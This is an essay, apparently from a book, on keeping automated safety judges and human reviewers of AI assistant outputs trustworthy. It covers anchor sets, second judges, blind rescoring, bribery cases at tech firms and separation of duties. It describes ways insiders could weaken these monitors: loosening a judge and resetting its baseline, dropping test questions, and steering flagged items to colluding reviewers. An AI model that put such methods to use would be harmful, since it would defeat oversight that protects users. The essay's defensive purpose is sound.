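A random sample of outputs makes a poor anchor set because violations are rare. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A safety team would do better to set a minimum number of violations and harmless cases for every topic, including borderline cases, since a small change in the criteria affects those first.

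Borderline cases are also the ones people disagree on. NCES expects scorers to agree almost completely on a simple two-point maths question but accepts 60% agreement on a complex six-point writing task. Several people should label each borderline anchor, and the operator should keep their individual answers so that an investigator can later tell whether the judge changed or the label was doubtful.

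Anchor cases have to stay out of the judge's training data, because a judge could learn those cases while still handling similar ones badly. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies this rule to updates of safety classifiers. An updated classifier goes live only if, on labelled cases that nobody used to train or adjust it, it catches nearly as many violations as the previous version and wrongly blocks few additional harmless items.

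After a legitimate change to the judge, the old *q* no longer applies. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on the same anchors and rescaling its scores to match the average and spread of the human scores. Without rescaling, long-term comparisons can be badly misleading. In Sunkavalli's data, one version change would have made an unchanged group of essays appear to decline by 133 points out of 1,000, but adjusting the scores with 100 anchor essays removed almost all of the false decline.

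But anyone who can reset *q* can also hide a change to the judge. If someone loosens the judge and then records its new average gap as the baseline, the test treats the loosened judge as normal. Changing the labels or replacing the anchors could have the same effect. A reset should therefore need approval from someone who didn't change the judge, and the old baseline should stay on record. The signed hashes that protect a system prompt can also protect the anchors, labels and baseline, since any edit would leave a mismatch.

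Even a well-protected anchor set misses some failures. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with human policy when users start asking for different things. The old anchors would not reveal the problem, because the judge would still score them as before. Labels also become outdated when the policy changes, so Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

### Hidden and rotating anchors

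Like the test requests for a system prompt, anchors should reach the judge by the same route as ordinary traffic. Otherwise, a good result shows only that the judge in a separate test system works. If anchors also have the same format as live outputs, the people who maintain the judge can't easily pick them out.

Testing companies do the same with human markers. They place answers that experts have already scored among the pupils' answers, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. Depending on the results, they may retrain or dismiss a marker, or have the work scored again.

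Rotating the anchors limits the damage if they become known and lets the operator add new topics. In an invented example, an operator with 200 anchors replaces 20 every month, so 180 connect each month with the next. The new anchors also need a baseline. If the current judge supplies it after someone has loosened that judge, the baseline will include the loosened scores. Scoring the new anchors with an archived copy of the approved judge, using its original criteria and cut-off, avoids this. That is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, as happened to Sunkavalli, who lost access to one judge partway through the study.

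Hiding the anchor set prevents outsiders from checking it, and changing it every month makes long-term comparisons harder. Keeping a small part permanently fixed, under separate control, preserves at least one continuous record.

### A second judge under another team

A second judge works on live outputs, so it can cover topics that have no anchors. Another team runs it on a random sample that includes outputs the first judge allowed, using the team's own copy of the policy and its own cut-off. The team then counts how often the two judges disagree.

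Suppose a sample of 10,000 outputs contains 100 violations, and two judges each catch 95% of them independently. The second judge catches about 5 violations that the first one missed. If someone loosens the first judge so that it catches only 70%, that number rises to almost 30. The team can read those outputs to see which topics they concern.

Real judges are less independent than this. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes by the same model mostly repeat its mistakes. For one small model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining models from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent, when they all used the same prompt. These tests were about which answer people preferred, but two safety judges that read the same policy file would be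 connected even more directly.

Disagreement between the two judges also doesn't show which one has changed, because the supplier may have updated the second while the first stayed the same. Running both on the same anchors does show this, so a second judge can supplement an anchor set but not replace it.

### Rescoring by an independent owner

As a further check, people outside the judge's team can rescore a sample of stored outputs without seeing the original decisions, then compare the results. They can use human reviewers, an archived judge or both. NAEP is again a rough guide to how much to rescore. NCES's *Science Interrater Agreement* says that a second person scores 5% of the answers in large samples and 25% in smaller ones.

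The outside owner has to draw the sample from the complete log. If the judge's own team chooses the cases, it can leave out the ones that matter, even unintentionally. The rescorers also need the version records stored with each decision, or they may find a problem but be unable to tell when it began.

Random samples contain few violations, so rescorers may reasonably add flagged or borderline cases, but this distorts simple comparisons. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that agreement rates and a standard significance test can both be misleading when a second group rescores a selected sample, whether people or software did the first scoring. Weighting the cases by how common they are in the full log corrects the expected agreement rate, but the usual calculations of statistical uncertainty may still be wrong.

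Outside rescoring is slower than an anchor alarm and gives more people access to users' conversations, but it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the right topics. If the judge stopped blocking advice on forged prescriptions three weeks ago, answers containing that advice are in the log, and a large enough sample will include some of them. A company might arrange outside rescoring every month and after each anchor alarm.

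## Human reviewers who approve what should be blocked

A reviewer can let a harmful output through by approving it, even when the system prompt is intact and the judge has flagged the output correctly. Wrong approvals raise *a*, the share of flagged harmful outputs that reviewers let through. They don't change any files, so every hash still matches, and the judge's scores stay the same. The only trace is an entry in the decision log, which records the item, reviewer, decision and time, but not the motive.

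### What a reviewer sees and decides

According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI looks for misuse with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known material. Trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation in context. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* also lists reports from users and outsiders as a source of flags. It says staff "may review" flagged content, so some flags probably never reach a person.

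A reviewer typically sees the flagged text, part of the surrounding conversation, the judge's score and the rule the text may have broken. The reviewer can allow the item, block it or escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise. Allowing it may release one reply or keep an account active. An active account is usually more useful to a dishonest user, who can use it to get many more replies.

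A reviewer who decides appeals can also undo a block that both the judge and an earlier reviewer got right. For example, if OpenAI stops the distribution of a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT), its builder can change it or appeal, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

Reviewers sometimes have to decide more than whether to allow or block something. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence. Reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer the user to the police. OpenAI wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister that it banned the account but made no referral, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. About a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police before management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff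 debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. In February 2026, Canadian police accused the user of killing eight people, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone was dishonest, and the terrible outcome is poor evidence that the people who made the decision were corrupt.

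Most items get far less discussion. In a hypothetical eight-hour shift with 400 items to clear, a reviewer working without breaks would have 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to judge one short reply, but not a long conversation in which the harmful request is split across several messages.

Technology companies often buy this kind of work from outside firms. Contractors in Nairobi label footage from Meta's smart glasses to help train its AI, according to PetaPixel's *Ex-Facebook Employee Investigated for Downloading 30,000 Private Photos* (2026). Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* reports that former moderators for Meta's social networks, hired by outside firms in Kenya, say they earned $1.50 an hour. An operator can hire AI reviewers in the same way, though neither of these groups reviewed a chat assistant's outputs. The operator may then know little about who the reviewers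 are or which of them know each other, and it needs a contract that gives it the complete decision log.

### Error, habit and collusion

Reviewers approve harmful outputs for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different response.

| Reason | Usual pattern in the decisions | Measure most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Occasional wrong approvals, mostly of borderline items and for many accounts | Second review |
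| Habitual approval | Quick approvals, including obvious violations, whoever the user is | Seeded items |
| Collusion | Sound decisions on most accounts, wrong approvals for one or a few | Second review and a comparison of reviewer–submitter pairs |

Reviewers easily fall into approving by habit because judges flag many harmless outputs. Suppose 950 of 1,000 flagged items are harmless. A hurried reviewer who approves all 1,000 without reading them is right 95% of the time, which will satisfy a supervisor who looks only at overall accuracy. But the reviewer has approved all 50 violations, so *a* is 100%. The operator therefore has to measure accuracy on violations separately. If many reviewers do badly on violations, the workload is a more likely cause than the reviewers themselves.

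A reviewer who colludes with the submitter (the user or customer whose output or account is under review) can leave *a*, the average share of harmful items wrongly approved, almost unchanged. If honest reviewers wrongly approve 10% of harmful items, and a corrupt reviewer approves everything from an accomplice who accounts for 1% of all harmful items, *a* rises only from 10% to 10.9%, even though human review no longer blocks anything the accomplice submits.

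### How corrupt approvals loosen the judge

If the operator uses reviewers' decisions to tune the automated judge, a corrupt approval can also let through outputs that the reviewer never saw.

In an invented example, the judge flags everything scoring above 0.7. The operator keeps that cut-off as long as reviewers block at least half of the items scoring between 0.7 and 0.8. In one month there are 400 such items, and 240 of them are violations. Honest reviewers would block all 240, or 60% of the items. If a corrupt reviewer approves 60 of those violations, the blocked share falls to 45%. The operator concludes that the judge is too strict and raises the cut-off to 0.8.

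From then on, the judge misses about 240 violations a month that it used to flag, most of them from users who had nothing to do with the corrupt reviewer. A higher *a* has led to a higher *m*, and dismissing the reviewer doesn't restore the old cut-off. Reviewers won't discover the mistake from the queue, because items that score below 0.8 no longer reach it.

Corrupt approvals pose the same risk when they are used as training labels. If the operator retrains a classifier on 10,000 decisions that include the 60 corrupt approvals, they make up 0.6% of the labels. But if all 60 involve forged prescriptions, and the training set contains only 200 violations on that subject, 30% of those violations are mislabeled. A check of overall label quality could easily miss this. The effect on the retrained classifier depends on the model and the training method.

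The operator should record which reviewer gave each label and have a second person confirm approvals before they influence the judge. If a reviewer is found to be corrupt, the operator can then remove that person's labels, retrain the judge and recalculate the cut-off. Testing each new judge on the anchor set also helps, provided the reviewers don't control the anchors' labels.

### Bribery in other kinds of review

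The bribery cases described here come from online marketplaces and social networks. None involves a reviewer of AI outputs, and an AI company that had such a case might never disclose it. The cases are still useful precedents because the staff involved had similar powers to restore an account, remove a post or decide an appeal.

The best documented case concerns Amazon. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), consultants to Amazon marketplace sellers paid over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors from 2017 onwards. The insiders restored suspended sellers and products, including dietary supplements that had drawn safety complaints and electronics that Amazon had flagged as flammable. The restored sellers and products then made more than $100 million in sales.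 Hundreds of seller accounts benefited, according to the indictment as quoted by the journalist Michael Kan.

Some of the insiders approved fraudulent appeals they had helped write. If Amazon had assigned appeals at random, these insiders would have had trouble ensuring that those appeals reached them. The insiders also suspended competitors' accounts, so checking only approvals would have missed part of the scheme.

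A support worker in Hyderabad took bribes, then left Amazon and recruited former colleagues. The scheme continued after Amazon fired one co-conspirator. A seller who had already paid an employee more than $20,000 for inside information then bribed more staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*. The IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023) describes another consultant who paid an employee in Seattle more than $18,000. He also bought internal notes explaining why Amazon had suspended his clients, which they could use to write their appeals. An operator should therefore restrict who can read reviewers' notes as well as who can change their decisions.

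A US judge sent three of the defendants to prison for 10 to 20 months and gave two others probation with home confinement. The former support worker from Hyderabad was still a fugitive in September 2023, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). None of these announcements explains how Amazon or the investigators discovered the scheme.

Information Age's *Facebook fires contractor for reactivating banned accounts* summarises messages, obtained by BuzzFeed News, between a Facebook contractor and the head of Ads Inc, a marketing firm that ran scam advertisements. The contractor reviewed two accounts, concluded that they clearly broke the rules and offered to reactivate them for money. The deal covered 59 advertising accounts for $5,000 at first and a monthly fee later, which Gizmodo's *Advertising Scammer Bribed a Facebook Employee to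 Keep Its Posts Up* puts at $3,000. If anyone asked, he planned to say he had reactivated them by accident. Facebook fired him after an inquiry from BuzzFeed News exposed him. The head of Ads Inc told a colleague that the contractor still had an accomplice on the policy team, but neither article confirms this.

The contractor had judged the accounts correctly, so more training in the rules would have made no difference. Training and routine checks also failed at the Chinese search company Baidu in 2012. Baidu fired four employees after finding suspicious deletions on its forum, and police arrested three of the four, according to iTnews' *Chinese search giant fires staff in bribery scandal*. Silicon UK's *Three Arrests In China Over Baidu “Post-Deleting” Services* quotes a spokeswoman who put the bribes at "tens of thousands of yuan". Baidu said it had continuously trained these staff in professional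 ethics, according to the BBC's *Baidu workers arrested for 'deleting posts for money'*. An unnamed Baidu official claimed that every deletion was subject to review, according to a column in SHINE. If that is true, the reviews either missed the corrupt deletions or caught them only after they were made.

Meta found that workers were abusing a tool for restoring access to locked accounts. Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* reports that over about a year, the company fired or disciplined more than two dozen workers, some of whom had allegedly taken thousands of dollars in bribes. Some of the workers were a contractor's security guards. Panorama.am's *Meta reportedly fired employees for hijacking user accounts* (2022) says an internal investigation led to the dismissals. Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking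 user accounts'* reports that use of the tool had grown and that Meta told employees to stop using it. The case involved account recovery rather than content review, but it shows that an organisation can give a sensitive power to people whose main job doesn't require it.

Intermediaries sometimes arrange the bribes. ChinaFile's *Dirty Business for China’s Internet Scrubbers* describes businesses that paid website staff to delete posts and articles for clients. In September 2025, the social network X alleged that cryptocurrency scammers had paid middlemen to try to bribe its staff to restore suspended accounts, according to The Block's *Crypto scammers allegedly tried to bribe X employees for account reinstatement* (2025). X announced legal proceedings but alleged only attempted bribery and gave no sums.

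The largest total taken by one insider in these cases is just over 585,000 yuan (about $91,800). A ByteDance employee took it over two years from users who wanted him to promote their videos, and a Beijing court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to Sixth Tone's *ByteDance Employee Jailed for Charging Users to Boost Their Posts*. He had the power to promote videos, but reviewing them for violations was not his job.

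For someone who earns $1.50 an hour, the first $5,000 from Ads Inc would be worth more than 400 eight-hour days of pay. Operators should watch more than their lowest-paid contractors, though, since the people who took bribes included an Amazon employee in Seattle and a Facebook contractor in Texas.

Where these reports explain how the misconduct was discovered, they cite odd deletions, an internal investigation or a journalist. None credits seeded items, blind second review or a comparison of reviewers. The evidence for those measures therefore comes mostly from calculations, and the results depend on assumptions that an operator has to check against its own queue.

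### Random assignment

If reviewers can pick items from the queue, a corrupt reviewer can pick an accomplice's. Random assignment removes that choice, which reduces the opportunity for collusion. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists opportunity, along with means and motive, as a factor in insider risk.

Suppose 2 of 20 reviewers collude with the same submitter. If an item needs approval from one randomly chosen reviewer, the chance that the reviewer is colluding is 2/20, or 10%. If it needs approval from two randomly chosen reviewers, the chance that both are colluding falls to 1/190, or 0.53%, because only one of the 190 possible pairs consists of the two colluders.

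The accomplice's chances are better than that because honest reviewers also make mistakes. The last column of the table applies if an honest reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful items (an invented rate) and reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Only friendly reviewers decide | Harmful item gets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly reviewer picks the item | 100% | 100% |
| One random reviewer | 10% | 19% |
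| Two random reviewers who must agree | 0.53% | 3.2% |

With two reviewers, most of the remaining 3.2% comes from pairs in which one is friendly and the other makes a mistake, so better training of honest reviewers also protects against collusion. The rule for disagreements matters too. If one approval were enough, the chance of getting at least one friendly reviewer would be 19%, almost double the chance with a single reviewer.

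These figures apply to one attempt. If a submitter can resubmit the same item and get a new reviewer each time, seven attempts give a 52% chance of reaching a friendly one. The operator should link repeated submissions and appeals to the original case and limit how many new decisions a submitter can get.

The pool of reviewers may also be smaller than it looks. If only four of the 20 can read a certain language, and both colluders are among them, the chance that a colluder is assigned to review text in that language rises to 50%. If two reviewers are assigned, the chance that both are colluders rises to one in six.

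Staff cuts make a colluding reviewer more likely to be assigned a case if the colluders keep their jobs. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Meta employees described teams that had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff as the company shifted moderation to AI. If a team of 20 with two colluders shrinks to ten and both colluders stay, the chance that a randomly assigned reviewer is a colluder doubles to 20%, and the chance that a randomly assigned pair are both colluders roughly quadruples to 2.2%. Meta says its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators on average. Even if that is right, an operator that replaces reviewers with an automated judge depends more on that judge and on the people who can change its criteria.

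The software that assigns items to reviewers also needs protection. It should record how each item reached its reviewer, including manual transfers, and reviewers shouldn't be able to reassign items themselves. If a customer has 160 flagged items and they are assigned randomly among 20 reviewers, each reviewer should get about 8. If one reviewer has decided 30 of them, someone should find out why before looking at the decisions.

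### Blind second review

Having two people decide every item doubles the work. Instead, one reviewer can decide each item, and a second, who doesn't know the first decision, can review a random sample of the approvals. The sample should also include some blocked items. Otherwise the second reviewer would know that the first had approved everything in it, and nobody would find corrupt blocks like those at Amazon.

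If the operator rechecks a share *s* of approvals, and there are *k* corrupt ones, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If the second review never errs, rechecking 5% of approvals has a 64% chance of catching at least one corrupt approval when there are 20, and a 95% chance when there are 60. If the second review misses one violation in five (an invented rate), the chances fall to 56% and 91%.

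A 5% sample is slow to find a problem because, on average, 19 corrupt approvals go through unchecked before it reaches one. Second review also usually happens after the output has reached the user, so it limits further harm but can't undo harm already done.

The operator can sample more heavily from high-risk approvals, such as those where the reviewer overruled a high score from the judge. In the next table, which uses invented figures, reviewers approve 10,000 items a month, 2,500 of them high-risk, and the operator can do 500 second reviews. The last two columns give the chance of finding at least one of 20 corrupt approvals.

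| How the operator spends 500 second reviews | If all 20 are high-risk | If none is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all approvals | 64% | 64% |
| 20% of high-risk approvals only | 99% | 0% |
| 250 high-risk approvals and 250 others | 88% | 49% |

Splitting the reviews is usually the safest choice, because the operator can't be sure that it has defined high risk correctly.

An audit can find a corrupt approval without being able to tell it from an honest mistake. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 items, 20 of them corruptly and about 20 more by mistake. A 5% sample contains 50 items, of which two on average are wrong. An honest colleague who made the usual number of mistakes would average one, and a difference of one is too small to justify an accusation.

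The second step is to recheck everything the reviewer approved for the same submitter. If the first reviewer made an isolated mistake, an independent reviewer will agree with most of the other approvals. If the independent reviewer would have blocked 19 of 20, the operator has a much stronger reason to investigate. The recheck takes little work because it covers 20 items instead of 1,000.

Second reviewers should preferably come from another team, site or employer. The Amazon recruiter approached people he had worked with, so colluders may well work in the same team. Reviewers from the same team may also misunderstand the policy in the same way and agree on a wrong decision.

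### What seeded items can and can't catch

Operators can test reviewers by mixing seeded items, which are cases with known correct answers, into the queue of real cases. Testing companies check exam markers the same way. Because the correct answer is already known, the check doesn't depend on another person's opinion at the time, as a second review does.

Suppose a careful reviewer approves 5% of violations and a careless one approves 30%. Each gets 20 seeded violations over a month, and the operator looks more closely at anyone who approves four or more. The binomial formula used for prompt tests gives the careless reviewer an 89% chance of reaching four and the careful reviewer a 1.6% chance.

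Among 20 careful reviewers, though, the chance that at least one reaches four in a given month is 27%. A bad result should lead to more seeded items or a conversation about the policy rather than immediate discipline. The operator should also seed some harmless items so that a reviewer can't get a perfect result by blocking everything.

A reviewer who favours a single person can pass this test easily. The seeded items come from invented submitters or from people he doesn't know, so he decides them as carefully as everyone else and has the same 1.6% chance of approving four or more. Facebook's contractor could tell that the accounts broke the rules and would probably have scored well. More seeded items wouldn't help, because the test measures ability and ordinary care. Good results shouldn't exempt a reviewer from second review.

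### Comparing pairs without accusing people by chance

If a reviewer favours one submitter, the favouritism should show up in the reviewer's approval rate for that submitter. In an invented example, an operator has 20 reviewers and 500 business customers, which makes 10,000 reviewer-customer pairs. Each customer has 160 flagged items in a quarter, so each reviewer decides about eight items per customer.

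For one customer, the other 19 reviewers approved 38 of 152 items, or 25%. The remaining reviewer approved seven out of eight. If that reviewer also had a 25% chance of approving each item, the probability of seven or more approvals would be

8 × 0.25⁷ × 0.75 + 0.25⁸ = 0.038%

That is about one in 2,600, which isn't proof of collusion because the operator has compared 10,000 pairs. If all of them had eight items and the same approval rate, nearly four on average would have a result at least this extreme by chance. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the operator would need a threshold of 0.0005% for each pair. Even eight approvals out of eight, with a probability of 0.0015%, wouldn't meet it.

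Reviewers also differ for innocent reasons. If this one approves half of all items for every customer, the chance of seven or more out of eight is 3.5%, which is unremarkable. Another reviewer may specialise in medical questions and get the harmless ones from a hospital's chatbot. A fair comparison estimates the approval chance *p*ᵢ for each item *i* from its topic, the judge's score and the reviewer's decisions for other customers. The expected number of approvals for the pair is the sum of these chances, and the excess is

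*x* − Σ*p*ᵢ

where *x* is the actual number of approvals. In the original example, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and the excess is 5.

The operator should then calculate the exact probability of an excess this large. A common shortcut divides the excess by its standard deviation and reads the probability from the normal curve. With only eight decisions, the shortcut gives about 0.002%, which is roughly 17 times too low and makes the evidence for an accusation look much stronger than it is.

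The comparison is best used to decide which approvals to recheck. The operator might shortlist every pair with at least seven approvals out of eight, expecting about four pairs to reach that number by chance. If the list has five pairs, someone independent would reread only 35 to 40 approved items, without being told why they were chosen. Pairs whose approvals were correct can then be taken off the list without any reviewer coming under suspicion.

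If many of a pair's approvals were wrong, new data can help distinguish chance from a lasting pattern. If five honest pairs each have a 25% approval rate and review eight items next quarter, the chance that at least one pair approves six or more is about 2%. If the approvals are dangerous, the operator shouldn't wait for those results, and can require a second approval for that customer's items in the meantime.

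Even a persistent excess of wrong approvals for one customer doesn't prove collusion, because the reviewer may have misunderstood a rule that affects that customer more than others. Evidence of contact or payment would have to come from investigating the reviewer. Statistical analysis also requires repeated decisions, so it can't detect a single approval sold to someone who appears in the queue only once. Random assignment and second review protect better against that.

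## Dividing authority so that no one person can weaken a control

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it, which can stop even a single corrupt approval before it takes effect. Its best-known form, two-person approval, requires a second authorised person to accept a change before it takes effect. Both ideas, and most of the objections to them, are much older than AI assistants.

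### Two keys for one lock

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computer security. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

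Requiring two people to make a change isn't enough, though, if one of them can take on the other's role. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that whether somebody can read a file also depends on whether he can change the list of people who may read it, and whether he can change who controls that list. Similarly, an engineer who can add herself to the group that approves prompt edits can approve her own edits, even if she isn't in that group now.

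David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 integrity model dealt with fraud and error in business records. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes its two main mechanisms. The "well-formed transaction" lets people change important data only through fixed procedures, and separation of duty gives each part of an operation to a different person. Clark and Wilson wanted separation of duty because a computer usually can't check whether its records match the world. For example, it can't check whether the goods on an invoice arrived, so one employee records the invoice, another confirms the delivery and a third releases the money. Similarly, software can confirm the exact wording of a prompt edit but not that the edit serves the operator and its users.

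One of the model's nine rules requires the system to keep a list of permitted combinations, each with the form

(user, procedure, data items)

and to refuse everything else. The entry (engineer A, propose edit, chat prompt) would let engineer A propose edits to the chat app's prompt. She couldn't approve them, and she couldn't touch the coding assistant's prompt.

### Rules about roles and rules about single changes

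A company can build such a list around roles. In Nash and Poland's example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment, and nobody does another role's work. They call this static separation of duties and say that real businesses don't usually work that way. A supervisor may verify a complicated invoice. A purchasing officer with spare time enters invoices when there is a backlog, but she never verifies one that she entered herself.

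Their alternative applies to single transactions. A person may do a step on an item if she has permission for that type of step and has done no other step on the same item. The system enforces this by attaching a label to each item, with a space for every step. Each space names the person who did the step or marks the step as open or not allowed. Before anyone acts, the system checks that her name isn't already in another space. If someone later alters the item, the system can reopen any steps the change invalidated.

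For a system prompt, the role-based version would permanently divide staff into writers and approvers. Under the transaction-based version, two engineers could each write edits and approve the other's. That suits a small team better, but the two could approve each other's work for years and eventually stop reading it carefully.

A less obvious weakness of the transaction-based rule is that it depends on what counts as one item. If the prompt and the test that checks it are separate items, an engineer can edit both without breaking the rule. A history-based rule could close this gap, for example by barring anyone who changed the test in the last 90 days from editing the prompt. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon, 1997) added a history-based form to the existing ones and found no single accepted meaning of "separation of duty". A company that claims to have separation of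 duties should therefore say which kind it means.

### What the NIST controls require

Several controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limit what an insider can do alone. One is separation of duties (AC-5), under which organisations identify and document the duties that need separating, then set people's access to match. Those who administer access rights shouldn't also administer audit functions. NIST claims only that this lowers the risk of malicious activity "without collusion".

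NIST calls two-person approval dual authorisation. Under AC-3(2), commands and other actions take effect only when two authorised people approve them. CM-5(4) applies the same rule to changes to system components and information. Both people need enough skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it. A policy manager who can't read the template that assembles a prompt wouldn't meet the skill requirement.

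NIST leaves a blank in each of these controls for the organisation to fill in. A company could require two people to approve firewall changes but let one engineer control the judge's cut-off, and it would still formally have dual authorisation. NIST warns that violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider all their systems together. This warning applies to AI safety controls because the prompt, the judging criteria and the review queue often belong to different teams.

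Guidance specific to AI developers is still in preparation. NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI in a project that covers configuration settings as well as weights and data. The project, called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* since 20 October 2026, still lists security controls for developers as a proposed use case. In January, NIST (2026) planned a separate report on these controls.

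### Five duties and three controls

A company can find its weak points by writing down who performs each duty for each control. The table describes the duties, and a company's version would also have names in every cell.

| Duty | System prompt | Judging criteria | Review decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Propose new wording | Propose changes to the policy text, scoring guide, cut-off or test cases | Decide a flagged item |
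| Approve | Accept the final assembled text | Accept the change after reading the verdicts it alters | Confirm high-risk approvals |
| Deploy | Put the approved text on the servers | Put the approved criteria and judge version into service | Run the software that assigns items and carries out decisions |
| Measure | Own the behavioural tests | Own the anchor set and its baseline | Choose seeded items and draw the sample for second review |
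| Audit | Keep the change log and compare live text with approved text | Keep the version log and arrange outside rescoring | Keep the decision log and check unusual patterns |

The names should include contractors and anyone who can grant themselves a role. *G.3.2 Separation of duties* in P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply chain risks, suggests preventing contracted developers from deploying their own code to production. This keeps writing and deploying separate in the table.

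The 15 cells form 105 possible pairs of duties, 30 within one control and 75 across two. Most are harmless. For example, a person who writes prompts for one product and draws the sample for second review in another can do little harm by combining the two duties. The next table lists six pairs that are dangerous, whether one person holds both duties or two people who hold one each collude.

| Duties combined | What becomes possible | Trace if one person holds both | Who could still catch two colluders |
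|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and approving the prompt | Harmful wording goes live with a valid approval | The same name as author and approver | The owner of the tests |
| Writing the prompt and owning its tests | An honest approver sees good results for harmful wording | Prompt and test edits under one name | An approver who reads the text itself |
| Writing the prompt and the judging criteria | The assistant gets worse while its measured violation rate stays level | Changes under one name in two separate histories | The owner of the anchor set |
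| Writing the criteria and resetting the anchor baseline | A looser judge looks normal | A new baseline soon after a change to the criteria | A team with a second judge |
| Reviewing items and assigning them | One customer's items always reach the same reviewer | Manual transfers in the assignment log | A blind second reviewer |
| Deploying changes and keeping the audit log | Unapproved text goes live and the record of it is unreliable | A mismatch with a copy of the log held elsewhere | The owner of the tests |

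Any check on approvals would detect the first combination, but the second can satisfy a two-person rule. Suppose the engineer who deletes the line about prescription drugs also owns the nightly test, which has 20 questions on each of 50 topics. If she removes the 20 on prescriptions as outdated, the other 980 still pass. Her approver, through no fault of his own, relied on a result that she controlled. The operator should therefore treat the list of test questions as a protected item, with a separate approver who reads any questions removed.

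The third combination is harder to spot because it crosses two controls. The team that tests the prompt may use the automated judge to score the answers, in which case whoever writes the judging criteria also influences the prompt's test results. Similarly, if the operator tunes the judge on reviewers' decisions, the reviewers help shape the judging criteria. An operator that checks each column of the duty table separately would miss both overlaps.

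The number of people in each role matters too. If any of 10 approvers can accept an edit and each has a 1% chance of being corruptible (an invented figure), the chance that at least one is corruptible is about 10%. With 40 approvers it is 33%. A writer who can choose her approver needs only one corruptible approver, so adding approvers for convenience makes collusion easier. Assigning approvers at random, as for flagged items, removes that choice.

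### How far rotation helps against collusion

NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty of second approver to reduce the risk of collusion. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that did this for banks. It produced authentication codes for payment instructions, and every instruction needed one authorising officer from a Green team and one from a Yellow team. The device recognised up to 12 officers, and each day a manager activated one or two from each team.

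Suppose each team has six officers, active officers are chosen at random each day, and one Green officer and one Yellow officer collude. If one officer per team is active, both colluders are on duty together on one day in 36. If two per team are active, it is one day in nine. Over 30 working days, the chance that they are on duty together at least once is 57% with one active officer per team and 97% with two.

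Rotation therefore protects item-by-item review better than it protects prompts and cut-offs. A corrupt reviewer has to keep approving an accomplice's items, so a partner available only one day in 36 is of little use. But a prompt edit or new cut-off stays in force once approved, so a single day together is enough. For those changes, the operator gains more by assigning the approver at random after the writer submits the edit, and by having another person recheck old approvals.

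The device also let its managers choose which officers were active, and a manager could be an authorising officer too. Such a manager could activate himself and an accomplice on the same day, so the rotation gave no protection against him. The duty table would reveal this flaw.

### When more approvers make each one less careful

Because most edits they see are harmless, approvers can start approving by habit, as reviewers of flagged outputs do. Requiring a third signature in response can make the problem worse.

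After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards may reduce security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. All three problems can also arise when people approve prompts and judging criteria.

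A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose the test results are misleading for one in ten harmful edits, and every approver trusts them. For the rest, each approver independently catches 80%. One approver would miss 28% of all harmful edits, two together would miss 13.6%, and three would miss 10.7%. Adding approvers can't bring the miss rate below 10%, but improving the test can.

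Social shirking means that people take less care because they expect others to do the work. One approver who catches 80% of harmful edits misses 20%. Two who work independently and each stay at 80% miss 4%. If each relies on the other and catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% a single careful approver misses. Adding a second approver helps only if each still catches more than about 55%.

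Overcompensation occurs when people take greater risks because they feel protected. A writer may stop testing her own edits because two colleagues will review them, or a manager may accept a more permissive prompt because he expects the automated judge to catch the worst answers.

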